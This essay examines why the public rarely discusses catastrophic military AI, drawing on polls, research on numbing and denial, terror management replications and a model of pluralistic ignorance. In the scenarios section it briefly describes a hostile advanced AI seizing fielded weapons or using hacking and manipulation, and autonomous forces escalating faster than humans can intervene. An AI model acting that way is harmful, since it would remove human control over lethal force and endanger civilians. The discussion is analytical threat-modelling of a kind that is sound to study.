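# Why people avoid talking about catastrophic military AI, and what helps them to

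## What people know, fear and say about military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once took human perception or judgement. Most of its uses are routine, such as planning supplies, predicting when equipment will fail and sifting intelligence. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the view that most applications will be in areas such as logistics and training, away from the battlefield. A smaller part is directly involved in killing, and some researchers and campaigners think this part could one day contribute to millions of deaths. People seem to find that possibility hard to talk about. This section describes what the possibility consists of, and what the public has heard, fears and says about it.

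### Weapons that choose targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets from sensor data, without a person choosing each target. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, uses nearly the same definition. People still build the weapon and switch it on, but what it hits depends on what its sensors detect afterwards. Some autonomous weapons are old. Dozens of countries mount automatic guns on their ships to shoot down incoming missiles, as Maas and colleagues point out, and hardly anyone objects to those.

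AI targeting support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide whether to strike. The United States used it in its 2026 war with Iran. It differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person approves each strike, at least formally. The distinction matters politically because the safeguards that AI policy groups propose tend to cover full automation but not targeting support, a gap that Mother Jones criticised in September 2026.

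The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, sorts autonomous weapons by target in an essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. The institute is most concerned about weapons that target people, and less about those that attack crewed vehicles and bases, which are more likely to be legitimate military targets. Defences against missiles and other machines are mostly uncontroversial, although a very good shield against ballistic missiles could upset the balance of nuclear deterrence.

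### Three catastrophic scenarios

A catastrophic military AI scenario is one in which military AI contributes to mass death. Maas and colleagues set their threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A war could kill far more than one million people without coming close to causing human extinction.

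In the swarm scenario, someone releases thousands of small drones, each carrying a lethal charge and enough computing power to find a person and kill them. The Future of Life Institute's essay classes such swarms as weapons of mass destruction because one person could kill a great many others without an army. The institute's estimate assumes that a mass-produced drone might cost $100 and that delivery doubles the price. If half the drones fail, each death takes two of them, or $400. A hundred thousand deaths would then cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in a single shipping container. An attacker could select victims by face, uniform or ethnic group and take over the territory with its buildings intact, which in the institute's view makes use more likely. Maas and colleagues judge that, at least in the near term, production limits and costs leave swarms uncompetitive with existing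 means of mass destruction. At the institute's price, a million deaths would cost $400 million, which many states could afford. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone could build and deliver working drones at close to that price, and the $100 figure is a guess about near-future manufacturing.

According to Maas and colleagues, AI in or around nuclear command has significantly more potential for catastrophe. This is a danger even if humans keep the launch decision. A military might use AI in early warning or to analyse intelligence, and each use adds places where software can fail or an operator can misread it. AI can also change what each side believes about the other. For example, a government that thinks its rival's software could locate its hidden missiles has a new reason to fire them early. Because a nuclear war could kill so many people, even a small change in its probability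 matters. The Future of Life Institute's essay uses estimates that put the chance of nuclear war between major powers at 0.5 to 20 percent over the next few decades, and assumes one to seven billion deaths in the first year. A one-tenth relative increase in that chance would add 500,000 deaths to the expected toll at the low end (a tenth of 0.5 percent of a billion) and about 140 million at the high end. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast.

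Military systems could also escape human control. The institute worries most about a clash between autonomous weapons that all work as designed. Commanders want weapons that behave predictably, but an enemy with autonomous weapons can exploit predictability and slowness. Each side therefore has reason to make its weapons faster and harder to predict, until two such forces meet and escalate before any person can step in. Another possibility is that a hostile advanced AI takes over weapons that armies have already fielded. Bogosian (2017), a forum post by a writer who had served in an artillery unit, reasonably replies that such an AI would have plenty of other tools, from hacking to manipulating people, and that military equipment is usually harder to break into than civilian equipment. This reply does not address the risk of escalation between two autonomous forces.

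### Awareness, worry, salience and conversation

Commentators on public opinion about AI often confuse four things. Awareness is whether a person has heard of an issue. Worry is how much it troubles them when somebody asks. Salience is how high they rank it among important problems. Conversation is whether they talk about it with others. A person can have a lot of one and almost none of the next, as a great many Americans did in 2026.

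Few Americans had heard a lot about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to a survey published in September 2026 by the Institute for Global Affairs, a research group, and the polling firm YouGov. Mother Jones reported that only 8 percent had. The magazine's figures for the other answers add up to more than 100 percent, so the 8 percent is the only one to rely on. The remaining respondents may still have known something, but the figure is low for a war that their own country was fighting, partly with the help of a commercial chatbot. Jonathan Guyer, who co-wrote the survey, thought people would be "pretty shocked" to learn that intelligence officers use the same tool they themselves use for homework and email.

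Many Americans fear AI in general. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll released by the news outlet Politico on September 16. In it, 17 percent of Americans thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online over the three days before the release, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

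Those three answers add up to 63 percent, and journalists have reported that total in rather different ways. Mother Jones wrote that more than 60 percent believe it at least moderately likely that AI will kill us all. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, in which 63 percent say AI "could destroy humanity one day". The second is much closer to what people answered, because somebody may call a risk moderate when they think the outcome is improbable but would be terrible.

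In polls, far more people say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival than say it is likely to cause extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The samples and dates differ too, so wording may not account for the whole gap, but any single figure for how many Americans fear extinction from AI depends mostly on whether the pollster asked about likelihood or concern.

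A poll with a more reliable sample found similar unease on a milder question. In late September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults, drawn at random from a NORC panel designed to represent the country. Boston 25 News reported that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll did not measure fear of extinction, but it does suggest that the unease in the online polls is not caused by who fills in online surveys.

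Most of these polls were taken during a few weeks when heads of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown and rogue AI agents were in the news, so they probably measured worry near a peak. But people were already worried before then. Jain's figure is from a poll that ended on June 3, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern among American liberals rising from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives was 45 percent and then 44 percent. People outside the United States are worried too. Politico also asked its question in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of adults in each of these countries saw at least a moderate risk.

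None of this is worry about military AI specifically. In the closest question from the September polls, Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, and 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order, with most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to hurt people and even more worried that people would use it to hurt others. Using AI to hurt others could mean an army with a drone swarm or a fraudster with a cloned voice, and the answers don't show which people had in mind. People do have firm views when a pollster names the military. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal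 force. But they may never have thought about the matter before they were asked.

Most voters who fear AI do not seem to treat it as a political priority. In the poll that Jain describes, just 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue, which means that more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely put something else first. Voters could name only two issues, and someone can sincerely believe in a distant disaster and still rank rent and medical bills above it because they are due this month. Some may not have meant their answer about extinction, since agreeing with a grim statement commits them to nothing. AI may have become a higher priority for voters between June and the November midterm elections. If it did, military AI was not obviously the reason, since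 the AP story names data centres as the AI issue with a prominent role in major races.

Conversation is the hardest of the four to measure, and pollsters seldom ask people whether they have told anyone what they think. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) comes closer than most polls to measuring it. The firm asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions in March and April 2026, recorded their spoken answers and sorted the transcripts. This method captures people's own words, which a list of options cannot, but they were still talking to a pollster who raised the topic. Neither this method nor an ordinary poll can show whether the same people would bring up drone swarms at dinner, or change the subject if a relative did.

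Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, was one of the people AP reporters interviewed alongside their poll. He named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his chief concern. Then he brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots kill nearly everybody, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." This is weak evidence, since he is one man answering a reporter, but he could easily picture killer machines from a film and did not know what to do about them.

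### Two conversations that rarely meet

Professional discussion of military AI has split between disarmament groups, who talk about autonomous weapons, and AI researchers, who talk about extinction.

The disarmament side is centred in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Ahead of a CCW conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations on a binding protocol. They listed unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability when somebody breaks the law. These are the concerns of human rights and humanitarian lawyers. The groups sometimes use stronger language, and one of their officials spoke of "existential dangers", but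 their case does not depend on a risk of human extinction.

Maas and colleagues reviewed the field of global catastrophic risk and found that, with a few exceptions, researchers had paid relatively little attention to how military uses of AI could lead to catastrophe. These researchers focused on future systems as capable as people across most tasks, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and tended to imagine them coming from civilian laboratories. When they did study military technology, they mainly looked for analogies, such as what the history of arms control might teach about governing AGI.

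In its essay, the Future of Life Institute complained about this neglect within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good and that takes extinction risk seriously. The institute had a strong impression that parts of the movement doubted the importance of autonomous weapons. It argued that the weapons matter because swarms could kill large numbers of people, because conflicts could escalate, and because governing them is practice for governing AGI. Both involve rival states, secrecy, a race that each side fears losing, and systems whose behaviour their owners cannot fully predict. The weapons are also unpopular and, the institute thought, have few powerful interests pushing for them, so a first agreement would be easier to win there. It also noticed a structural cause of the split: bodies that work on AI governance, such as the OECD, often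 leave military matters out on purpose because it is easier to agree without them.

The institute added that it had not seen the sceptical case made in any detail or in writing. Bogosian's post, on the movement's own forum, is such a case. Bogosian denies that death by autonomous weapon is a special evil. Soldiers do not weigh the ethics of each shot, on this account; they memorise rules of engagement and lay down fire on positions. In an artillery strike an observer requests fire, a direction centre checks the coordinates and a gun crew carries out the order, and at no point does one person sit down to deliberate about the killing. When innocent people die, blame often falls on the commander who set bad procedures, and it could fall in the same way on the engineer who did. I find no easy answer to this as a description of armies, one might say, but a critic can

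 accept all of it and still point out that a gun crew is able to refuse an unlawful order. The Future of Life Institute's essay makes that point: a weapon that always obeys removes an existing barrier to atrocity, and a weapon that can disobey is dangerous for other reasons.

The two sides' disagreement about consequences is closer to one that evidence could settle. A common worry is that governments will fight more wars once they risk machines instead of soldiers. Bogosian modelled this, assuming that civilians make up half of war deaths, and found that robots would raise total casualties only if governments counted the difference between losing an army of people and losing a comparable army of machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. Bogosian thought casualties could rise or fall. On escalation, the post concedes that machines react faster, but argues that a clash without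 human deaths has less political impact, since a country can accept payment for lost machinery but not for lost soldiers.

The institute counts differently because it includes nuclear war. Suppose machines spare 50,000 soldiers in some conflict, and a nuclear exchange would kill a billion people. Replacing the soldiers with machines would then kill more people on average than it saves if it raises the chance of that exchange by more than one in 20,000. Nobody can measure a probability that finely, so the argument depends on whether autonomous weapons raise the risk at all. Bogosian's point about political sting is a good one if clashes between machines stay between machines, but if they spread to crewed ships or missile sites within minutes, there may be no time for anyone to offer compensation. That second possibility seems serious enough to make the neglect hard to defend, even for someone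 who accepts everything Bogosian says about artillery.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority said the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, which is a reason to read the questions with care, but the respondents are not the usual audience for talk of extinction.

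Specialists, then, can discuss catastrophic military AI when someone prompts them to. Many members of the public already fear AI but have heard little about its use in weapons. This must explain part of their silence, since people can't discuss a use of AI they have never heard of. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because films have shown drone swarms and wars started by machines for decades, and people readily discuss other things they only half understand. What else stops people who already fear AI from discussing these scenarios?

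## Numbing, denial and the avoidance of frightening information

People may avoid talking about catastrophic military AI because the subject is too frightening. Psychologists and campaigners have variously suggested that people go numb, deny the danger, or deliberately avoid hearing about it. These explanations predict different behavior, so evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Two kinds of psychic numbing

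In the 1960s the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, who told him that they had very quickly stopped feeling anything. He called this psychic numbing, and in an interview with Michigan Public (2023) he defined it as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Numbing can be useful, because a rescue worker who felt the full horror of every corpse might be unable to carry on.

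Lifton later applied the idea to Americans who had never been near a bombed city. In an interview for Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he argued that after the invention of the hydrogen bomb, Americans understood that such weapons could end the world, then suppressed that knowledge through numbing. This was a large extrapolation from his work with survivors. *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) discusses his method of interviewing individuals and looking for shared themes. That method seems reasonable for people who lived through the same explosion, but when the claim is about a whole country, it is hard to say what would count against it. A calm person might be numb, be badly informed, or think nuclear war is unlikely.

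The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the same term for something easier to measure, which is that concern fails to grow in step with the number of victims. News of 200 threatened lives does not distress people twice as much as news of 100, as Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing* puts it. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this "psychophysical numbing" to keep it apart from Lifton's idea. They compare it to eyesight: in some studies, a light has to become four times as intense before it looks twice as bright. They also cite earlier experiments on how people judge the size of wars, in which

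perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^0.32

where k is a constant. With that exponent, a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. (The paper's own example, nine times the deaths for three times the size, would need an exponent of 0.5.) But when the experimenters gave the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional. Whatever causes this kind of numbing, a change of units can nearly remove it.

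Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three experiments, and the second has held up best. They asked 162 students at the University of Oregon to read about Rwandan refugees who would die of a waterborne disease unless they got clean water. A small country could send a plane with equipment that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whether it went to a camp of 11,000 refugees or one of 250,000. The plane would meet 45 percent of the need for water in the smaller camp but only 2 percent in the larger one.

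On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit of sending the plane at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp, since that belief would justify preferring small camps. The remaining students marked down large camps just as much when 93 percent of the need there was already covered as when water was shortest. This suggests they weren't worried that people in large camps would riot over scarce water or infect each other again, since that worry should have lowered the ratings most during the worst shortages.

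In the third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two thirds of them gave a higher number when the disease killed more people. That group's median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Yet when the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, more than 60 percent ranked them by lives saved.

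Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The plane experiment produced the original result both times. The first experiment, in which people compared aid for a refugee camp with a jobs or transport programme, produced the opposite result in all three attempts, with people preferring to save lives in the larger camp. So Slovic's numbing is real in some settings, but it depends a good deal on how the choice is presented.

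It also has limited relevance to silence about military AI. It could explain why an estimate of a million deaths from a drone swarm moves people little more than an estimate of a hundred thousand, but people whose concern has levelled off are still concerned and could still talk. Slovic and others make the stronger claim that concern sometimes falls as the number of victims rises. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* explains the difference between the two claims. In *If I Look At The Mass*, Slovic argues that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person become indifferent when that person is one of many. These findings are mostly about helping strangers. In a global catastrophe, the listener and their children are among the possible victims, and I would not assume that people go numb to their own deaths in the same way.

 

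Olivola, writing for the British Academy, offers a rival account of why large numbers move people so little, suggesting that people judge a death toll against the ones they usually hear about. Most deadly events kill few people, so people get plenty of practice telling two deaths from ten and almost none telling a million from two million. On this account, a medium-sized disaster should shock people more in a country that rarely sees mass deaths, such as Britain. If Olivola is right, people react weakly to a million deaths mostly because such tolls are unfamiliar, not because their feelings have shut down.

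### Denial and looking away

Suppose a woman sees a headline about armies testing drone swarms. If she reads the article, believes it and feels nothing, she is numb in Lifton's sense. If the thought is so unpleasant that she persuades herself it could never happen, she is in denial. If she guesses what the article contains, would rather not know, and scrolls past without opening it, she is avoiding information. Avoidance is hard to detect from outside because she might also scroll past if she were bored or late for work.

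The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, explained why he came late to its dangers by saying, "I didn't want to think too much about it". PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, quotes him on its page *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. He thought it was hard for his ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and did not attribute his avoidance to fear of death. Most people have no such stake in AI, although some soldiers, engineers and investors do.

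PauseAI also lists denial among the reasons people dismiss the risk, and suggests that those who call AI safety a cult may be reacting out of fear. A forum post, *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, makes a similar point through an invented scientist who learned as a child to cope with distress by telling himself that all was well, and who now does the same about AI. Both accounts rest on observation and anecdote. The forum post does grant that there are rational arguments against the risk. This matters because a diagnosis of denial is almost impossible to refute, since people who disagree firmly seem to confirm it. Bogosian, for example, the former artilleryman who argued in detail that autonomous weapons pose no special danger, may be wrong, but he had clearly thought about the subject.

 

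### The argument from death

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give the most developed version of the claim that fear keeps people away from the subject. They want the public to press for AI regulation and think talk of extinction is a poor way to bring that about. Their main argument is that reminders of death make people defensive, and a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is one, so most people will dismiss it even if its boldness catches their attention at first. They add that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to face such a message.

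The first premise comes from terror management theory, which social psychologists proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people know they will die, and they protect themselves from this knowledge by believing in a culture that gives their lives lasting meaning. A reminder of death should therefore strengthen their commitment to that culture. In a classic experiment from 1994, Americans who imagined their own death then expressed more pro-American views than those who imagined watching television.

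Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to repeat that experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories used a procedure that experts in the theory had advised on, and others designed their own. The effect did not appear in either group of laboratories. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, report an overall estimate of 0.07 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval -0.03 to 0.17). Klein and colleagues concluded that the original finding was a false positive, or that it depends on conditions that nobody fully understands or that no longer exist.

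Three defenders of the theory, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, replied that the team had departed from its own published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants per condition at each laboratory. When they kept only the laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect in line with the original. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 different sets of exclusions, including those of both sides. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the results. With 2,211 participants, the data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1. Under the defenders' exclusions, which left between 225 and 699 people, the data hardly favoured either hypothesis. Only two of the 45 sets favoured an effect, and only weakly, by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. The defenders' complaint about the plan was fair, but their exclusions leave too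 little data to support the original finding.

Many Labs 4 tested only one of the hundreds of experiments behind terror management theory. Chen and colleagues reviewed between 643 and 825 of them in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025). Their statistical methods gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most were too small to detect the effects they tested for and many individual results may be spurious. They advised anyone attempting a replication to expect a correlation of 0.18 and to follow expert guidance strictly. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic of the field called the review a possible "nail in the coffin" for the theory, because it found clear signs that researchers had published their successes and left out their failures.

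The milder reading seems closer to the evidence, but it doesn't support Trippenbach and colleagues much. A correlation of 0.18 equals a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between two equal groups, more than twice the upper end of the interval in Many Labs 4. And if the effect appears only when experimenters follow expert guidance exactly, it doesn't explain well how millions of people react to headlines they skim on their phones.

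Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step, whether reminders of death make people think about death at all. In 22 laboratories across 11 countries, more than 3,400 students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some of them then filled in missing letters in 25 words, six of which could become words about death. For example, "COFF_ _" could be "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death words on average, a real but very small effect. The extra words were most common straight after the writing task, whereas many terror management theorists hold that people push thoughts of death away at first and that the thoughts return later. Most of the data came from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when death may have been on the minds of both groups.

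Rife and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile their result with Many Labs 4: writing exercises may remind people of death too weakly to make them defensive. A stronger reminder might still do so, which means the first premise could still be true, though the experiments give it little support. Everyday life gives it more, since many people avoid talking about their own death, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on cancer care in which patients and relatives find such conversations hard. But a patient with cancer faces a particular death, probably soon, unlike a voter hearing about AI in 2040.

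The second premise is that talk of extinction reminds people of their own death. Trippenbach and colleagues infer this from the bluntness of the message. It could be true of some messages and false of others, and researchers could easily check with the word test. They could compare how many death-related words people produce after reading an article about AI and extinction and after reading one about AI and unemployment. If several minutes of writing about one's own corpse adds only a sixth of a word on average, an article about AI may add less.

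Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The theory predicts that people will defend their own outlook, and many people's outlook is hostile to technology companies or to war. A reminder of death might make them more willing to believe the worst about military AI. The polls also cast doubt on the claim that people dismiss the message. Most Americans in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which about 60 percent are concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues show that this concern has not led to mass political action, but people can fully believe a warning without acting on it.

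Their figures on internet searches also suggest that death by itself doesn't put people off. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through years of public warnings, which might reflect avoidance or lack of interest. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including those of minors. Those stories were about death, yet they led people to look for more information. In the same paper's message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction also did better than warnings about extinction.

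### Doubling, and the lack of anything to compare it with

Trippenbach and colleagues give two further reasons why warnings of extinction fail. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps doubling. In the usual example, a chessboard has one grain of wheat on the first square and twice as many on each square after it, so the last square holds about nine quintillion grains. Highly educated people make this mistake too, even when they know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias makes forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, feel unrealistic to the public.

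This is plausible for forecasts of that kind, but it explains very little about military AI, because the main catastrophic scenarios do not depend on runaway growth. A false alarm in a nuclear warning system could trigger a launch of existing missiles that would kill hundreds of millions of people. A swarm of a hundred thousand drones requires a factory and a buyer, which are both easy to picture.

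The other reason is the self-reference effect, the psychological finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this to interest and belief, and argue that people struggle to engage with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives, such as nanomachines that take human bodies apart molecule by molecule. Their claim goes beyond the memory finding, but it is reasonable enough on its own.

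This explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument from death, however. If talk of extinction frightens people by making them think of their own deaths, they already see the danger as personal, whereas people who cannot connect extinction with themselves are unlikely to put up a defence against death. Different people could react in different ways, but a campaigner would need to know which reaction a listener was having, because the remedies are opposite. PauseAI, for instance, recommends making the danger more personal by reminding listeners that humanity includes their friends and family, which should make matters worse if Trippenbach and colleagues are right about death.

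### Nuclear war as a test

A threat can be deadly and abstract without silencing people. Nuclear war would kill on the same scale as the worst AI scenarios, and nobody has lived through a full one, yet in the early 1980s millions of people discussed it, marched about it and watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States.

By Lifton's account in *War Begets War*, the doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons bluntly told audiences that medicine could do nothing after a nuclear war and that, besides, "you'll be dead, and we'll be dead". Their international organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) thought that even the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust block the sun and everyone starves, had improved conversation between hawks and doves, because both now knew that they would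 die. Lifton belonged to the doctors' movement and was giving his impression, so this is weak evidence about the public as a whole, but it is the opposite of what the argument from death would lead us to expect.

Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection in a footnote. They say nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because two cities had been destroyed with nuclear weapons and every schoolchild saw the pictures. Many millions also remembered the firebombing of cities in Europe and Asia during the Second World War. Anti-nuclear campaigners could therefore draw on personal experience in a way that campaigners on AI cannot.

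This explanation works fairly well for Germany, Britain or Japan, where anyone over about 45 might remember an air raid. It works less well for the United States, since the war had left the cities of the American mainland intact and most Americans under 38 had been born after it ended. Memories of the war were also much fresher in 1956 than in 1983, so if they were the main cause of concern, it should have declined steadily over those years. According to Lifton, most Americans were only beginning to give up the illusions that had made nuclear weapons seem manageable by the 1980s. Memory may have made the danger easier to imagine, but something else must have made people talk about it when they did.

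If people who remember bombed cities can discuss the end of the world, as in the footnote, then a reminder of death is not enough to make them reject a warning, and the lack of reference points is the only explanation left. That explanation is rather weak for military AI. A nuclear war started by a software error would look like any other nuclear war, so people could use the pictures of Hiroshima to imagine it. They lack reference points only for how the software leads to the war.

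Another possible source of silence is officials' fear that frightened citizens will act. Lifton describes a 1956 panel that the US National Security Council and the civil defence agency set up to study how awareness of nuclear annihilation affected the public. The panel worried that stressing the danger would make most people want to avoid nuclear war "no matter what the cost", and so weaken support for policies that risked one. It did not report that Americans were too numb to care. It recommended calm local discussions with fewer images of disaster, but the idea drew little enthusiasm and the government never carried it out. The officials may have been mistaken about how people would react, though they had good reason to take the question seriously.

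Public attention to nuclear weapons later faded. Lifton was disappointed by how little rational discussion of them he heard before the American election of 2024. Fading memory could explain this, since few people who remembered the war were still alive, but the end of the Cold War could explain it equally well.

### Deciding not to dwell on it

Some silence that looks like avoidance may be a sensible use of attention. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told AP reporters that he could do nothing to control AI, did not deny the danger and brought it up himself. PauseAI compares the feeling of powerlessness to a cancer diagnosis. The group may not have intended it, but the comparison supports this point, because a patient who understands that an illness is incurable can stop reading about it and spend the time with family without being in denial.

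Someone who has decided not to dwell on military AI accepts that the danger may be real and has concluded that more thinking would not help, whereas someone who is avoiding the subject stays away from facts that might lead to a different conclusion. Offering both people something useful to do should show which is which, because the first has a reason to listen and the second still wants to avoid the subject. An ordinary poll cannot show this, because it records both as worried people who have not mentioned it to anyone.

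The decision to avoid the subject can be reasonable and still mistaken. A truck driver is right that he alone cannot change which drones an army buys, but a few million voters might, and mentioning the subject to a friend takes almost no effort. Whether it seems worth the effort depends partly on whether he expects the friend to care.

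## Silence that comes from misjudging what others think

Someone who worries about drone swarms may keep quiet because they wrongly assume that everyone else finds the subject dull or absurd. If enough people make the same mistake, the public looks calm even though many people are worried. This can happen without anyone being numb or in denial. Researchers can test for it fairly easily by asking people what they think and then what they believe others think.

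### How a worried group can stay silent

Pluralistic ignorance means that most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. In the best-known example, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported in 1993 that Princeton University students thought the average student was more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), a modelling paper that tries to reproduce what happened next, describes how the men's private attitudes had moved towards the drinking culture by December, while other students kept their doubts, went on drinking and felt alienated. So a false belief about a group can become truer over time, because people adjust to a norm that few of them liked.

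The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described the spiral of silence in 1974. People who think they are in a minority speak less, so others hear their view less often and think it is even rarer, and then even fewer people speak. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) cites a recent American case. Most Republicans support childhood vaccines, but when these supporters see an online discussion dominated by vaccine opponents from their own party, they expect conflict and participate less. A spiral of silence can also occur without any misjudgment, because people who correctly think they are in a minority can go quiet for the same reason.

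In an invented village of 100 people, 70 are worried about military AI, but each villager believes that only 30 are. Nobody likes to raise the subject unless they think at least half the village is worried too, so all 70 keep quiet. When nobody mentions it, the villagers lower their guesses. If each guess moves halfway towards the number of worried voices they have heard, which is zero, it falls to 15 and then to 7.5. If the village then holds a show of hands, everyone sees 70 hands and the worried people start talking, although none of them has become more worried.

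A village where only five people cared would be just as quiet before a show of hands, and it would stay quiet afterward. Indifference and pluralistic ignorance both produce silence, but people respond differently when they learn what others really think.

False consensus is the tendency to think one's own view is more common than it is. A group can show signs of both false consensus and pluralistic ignorance, although the two seem like opposites. Suppose the worried villagers guess that 40 people are worried and the others guess 20. Each side's guess leans towards its own view, which is how researchers usually detect false consensus, but both guesses are far below the true number, 70. In a group like this, the people who might speak up are the ones who think more people share their worry, so false consensus should weaken the silence somewhat.

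### A model of how the mistake starts and ends

In February 2026, Gavrilets and colleagues published a mathematical model of pluralistic ignorance in which a population chooses between an old norm and a new one. The paper does not discuss AI, but the old norm could be dismissing the danger of military AI and the new one could be treating it as serious.

Three numbers describe each person. The action x is 1 if the person publicly supports the new norm, -1 if they support the old one and 0 if they stay silent. The private attitude y runs from -1 (wholly for the old norm) to 1 (wholly for the new). The third number, ỹ, is the person's guess at the average attitude of everyone else. People choose the action that gives them the highest value of

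u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

The term b is the benefit of supporting the new norm, and c is what a person loses by speaking at all. The weight k₁ measures how much people care about acting on their own attitude, and k₂ measures how much they care about fitting in. Silence always has a value of zero.

Suppose a woman is fairly worried (y = 0.5) but thinks that others are dismissive (ỹ = −0.4). Let b be 0, c be 0.3 and both weights be 1. These values are invented. Voicing her worry gives her −0.3 + 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2 and dismissing the danger gives her −0.4, so she stays silent. She would speak if she learned that the average attitude is really 0.2, which would raise the value of speaking to 0.4. She would also speak if the cost of speaking dropped to 0.05, which would raise the value to 0.05 even though she still misjudges others. If instead she cares three times as much about fitting in (k₂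 = 3), dismissing the danger gives her 0.4, so she publicly dismisses a risk that she privately fears. Economists and political scientists call this preference falsification.

After each round, people's attitudes shift towards what they have just done, the behaviour they see around them, and whichever norm brings a benefit. Their guesses shift towards their own attitude, rather like false consensus, and towards the behaviour they see. That behaviour is averaged over only the people who took a side, so silent people aren't counted. If 5 worried villagers speak up, 15 unworried ones scoff and 80 say nothing, the average is (5 − 15)/20 = −0.5. A listener would conclude that three quarters of the village dismisses the danger, when 70 percent is worried.

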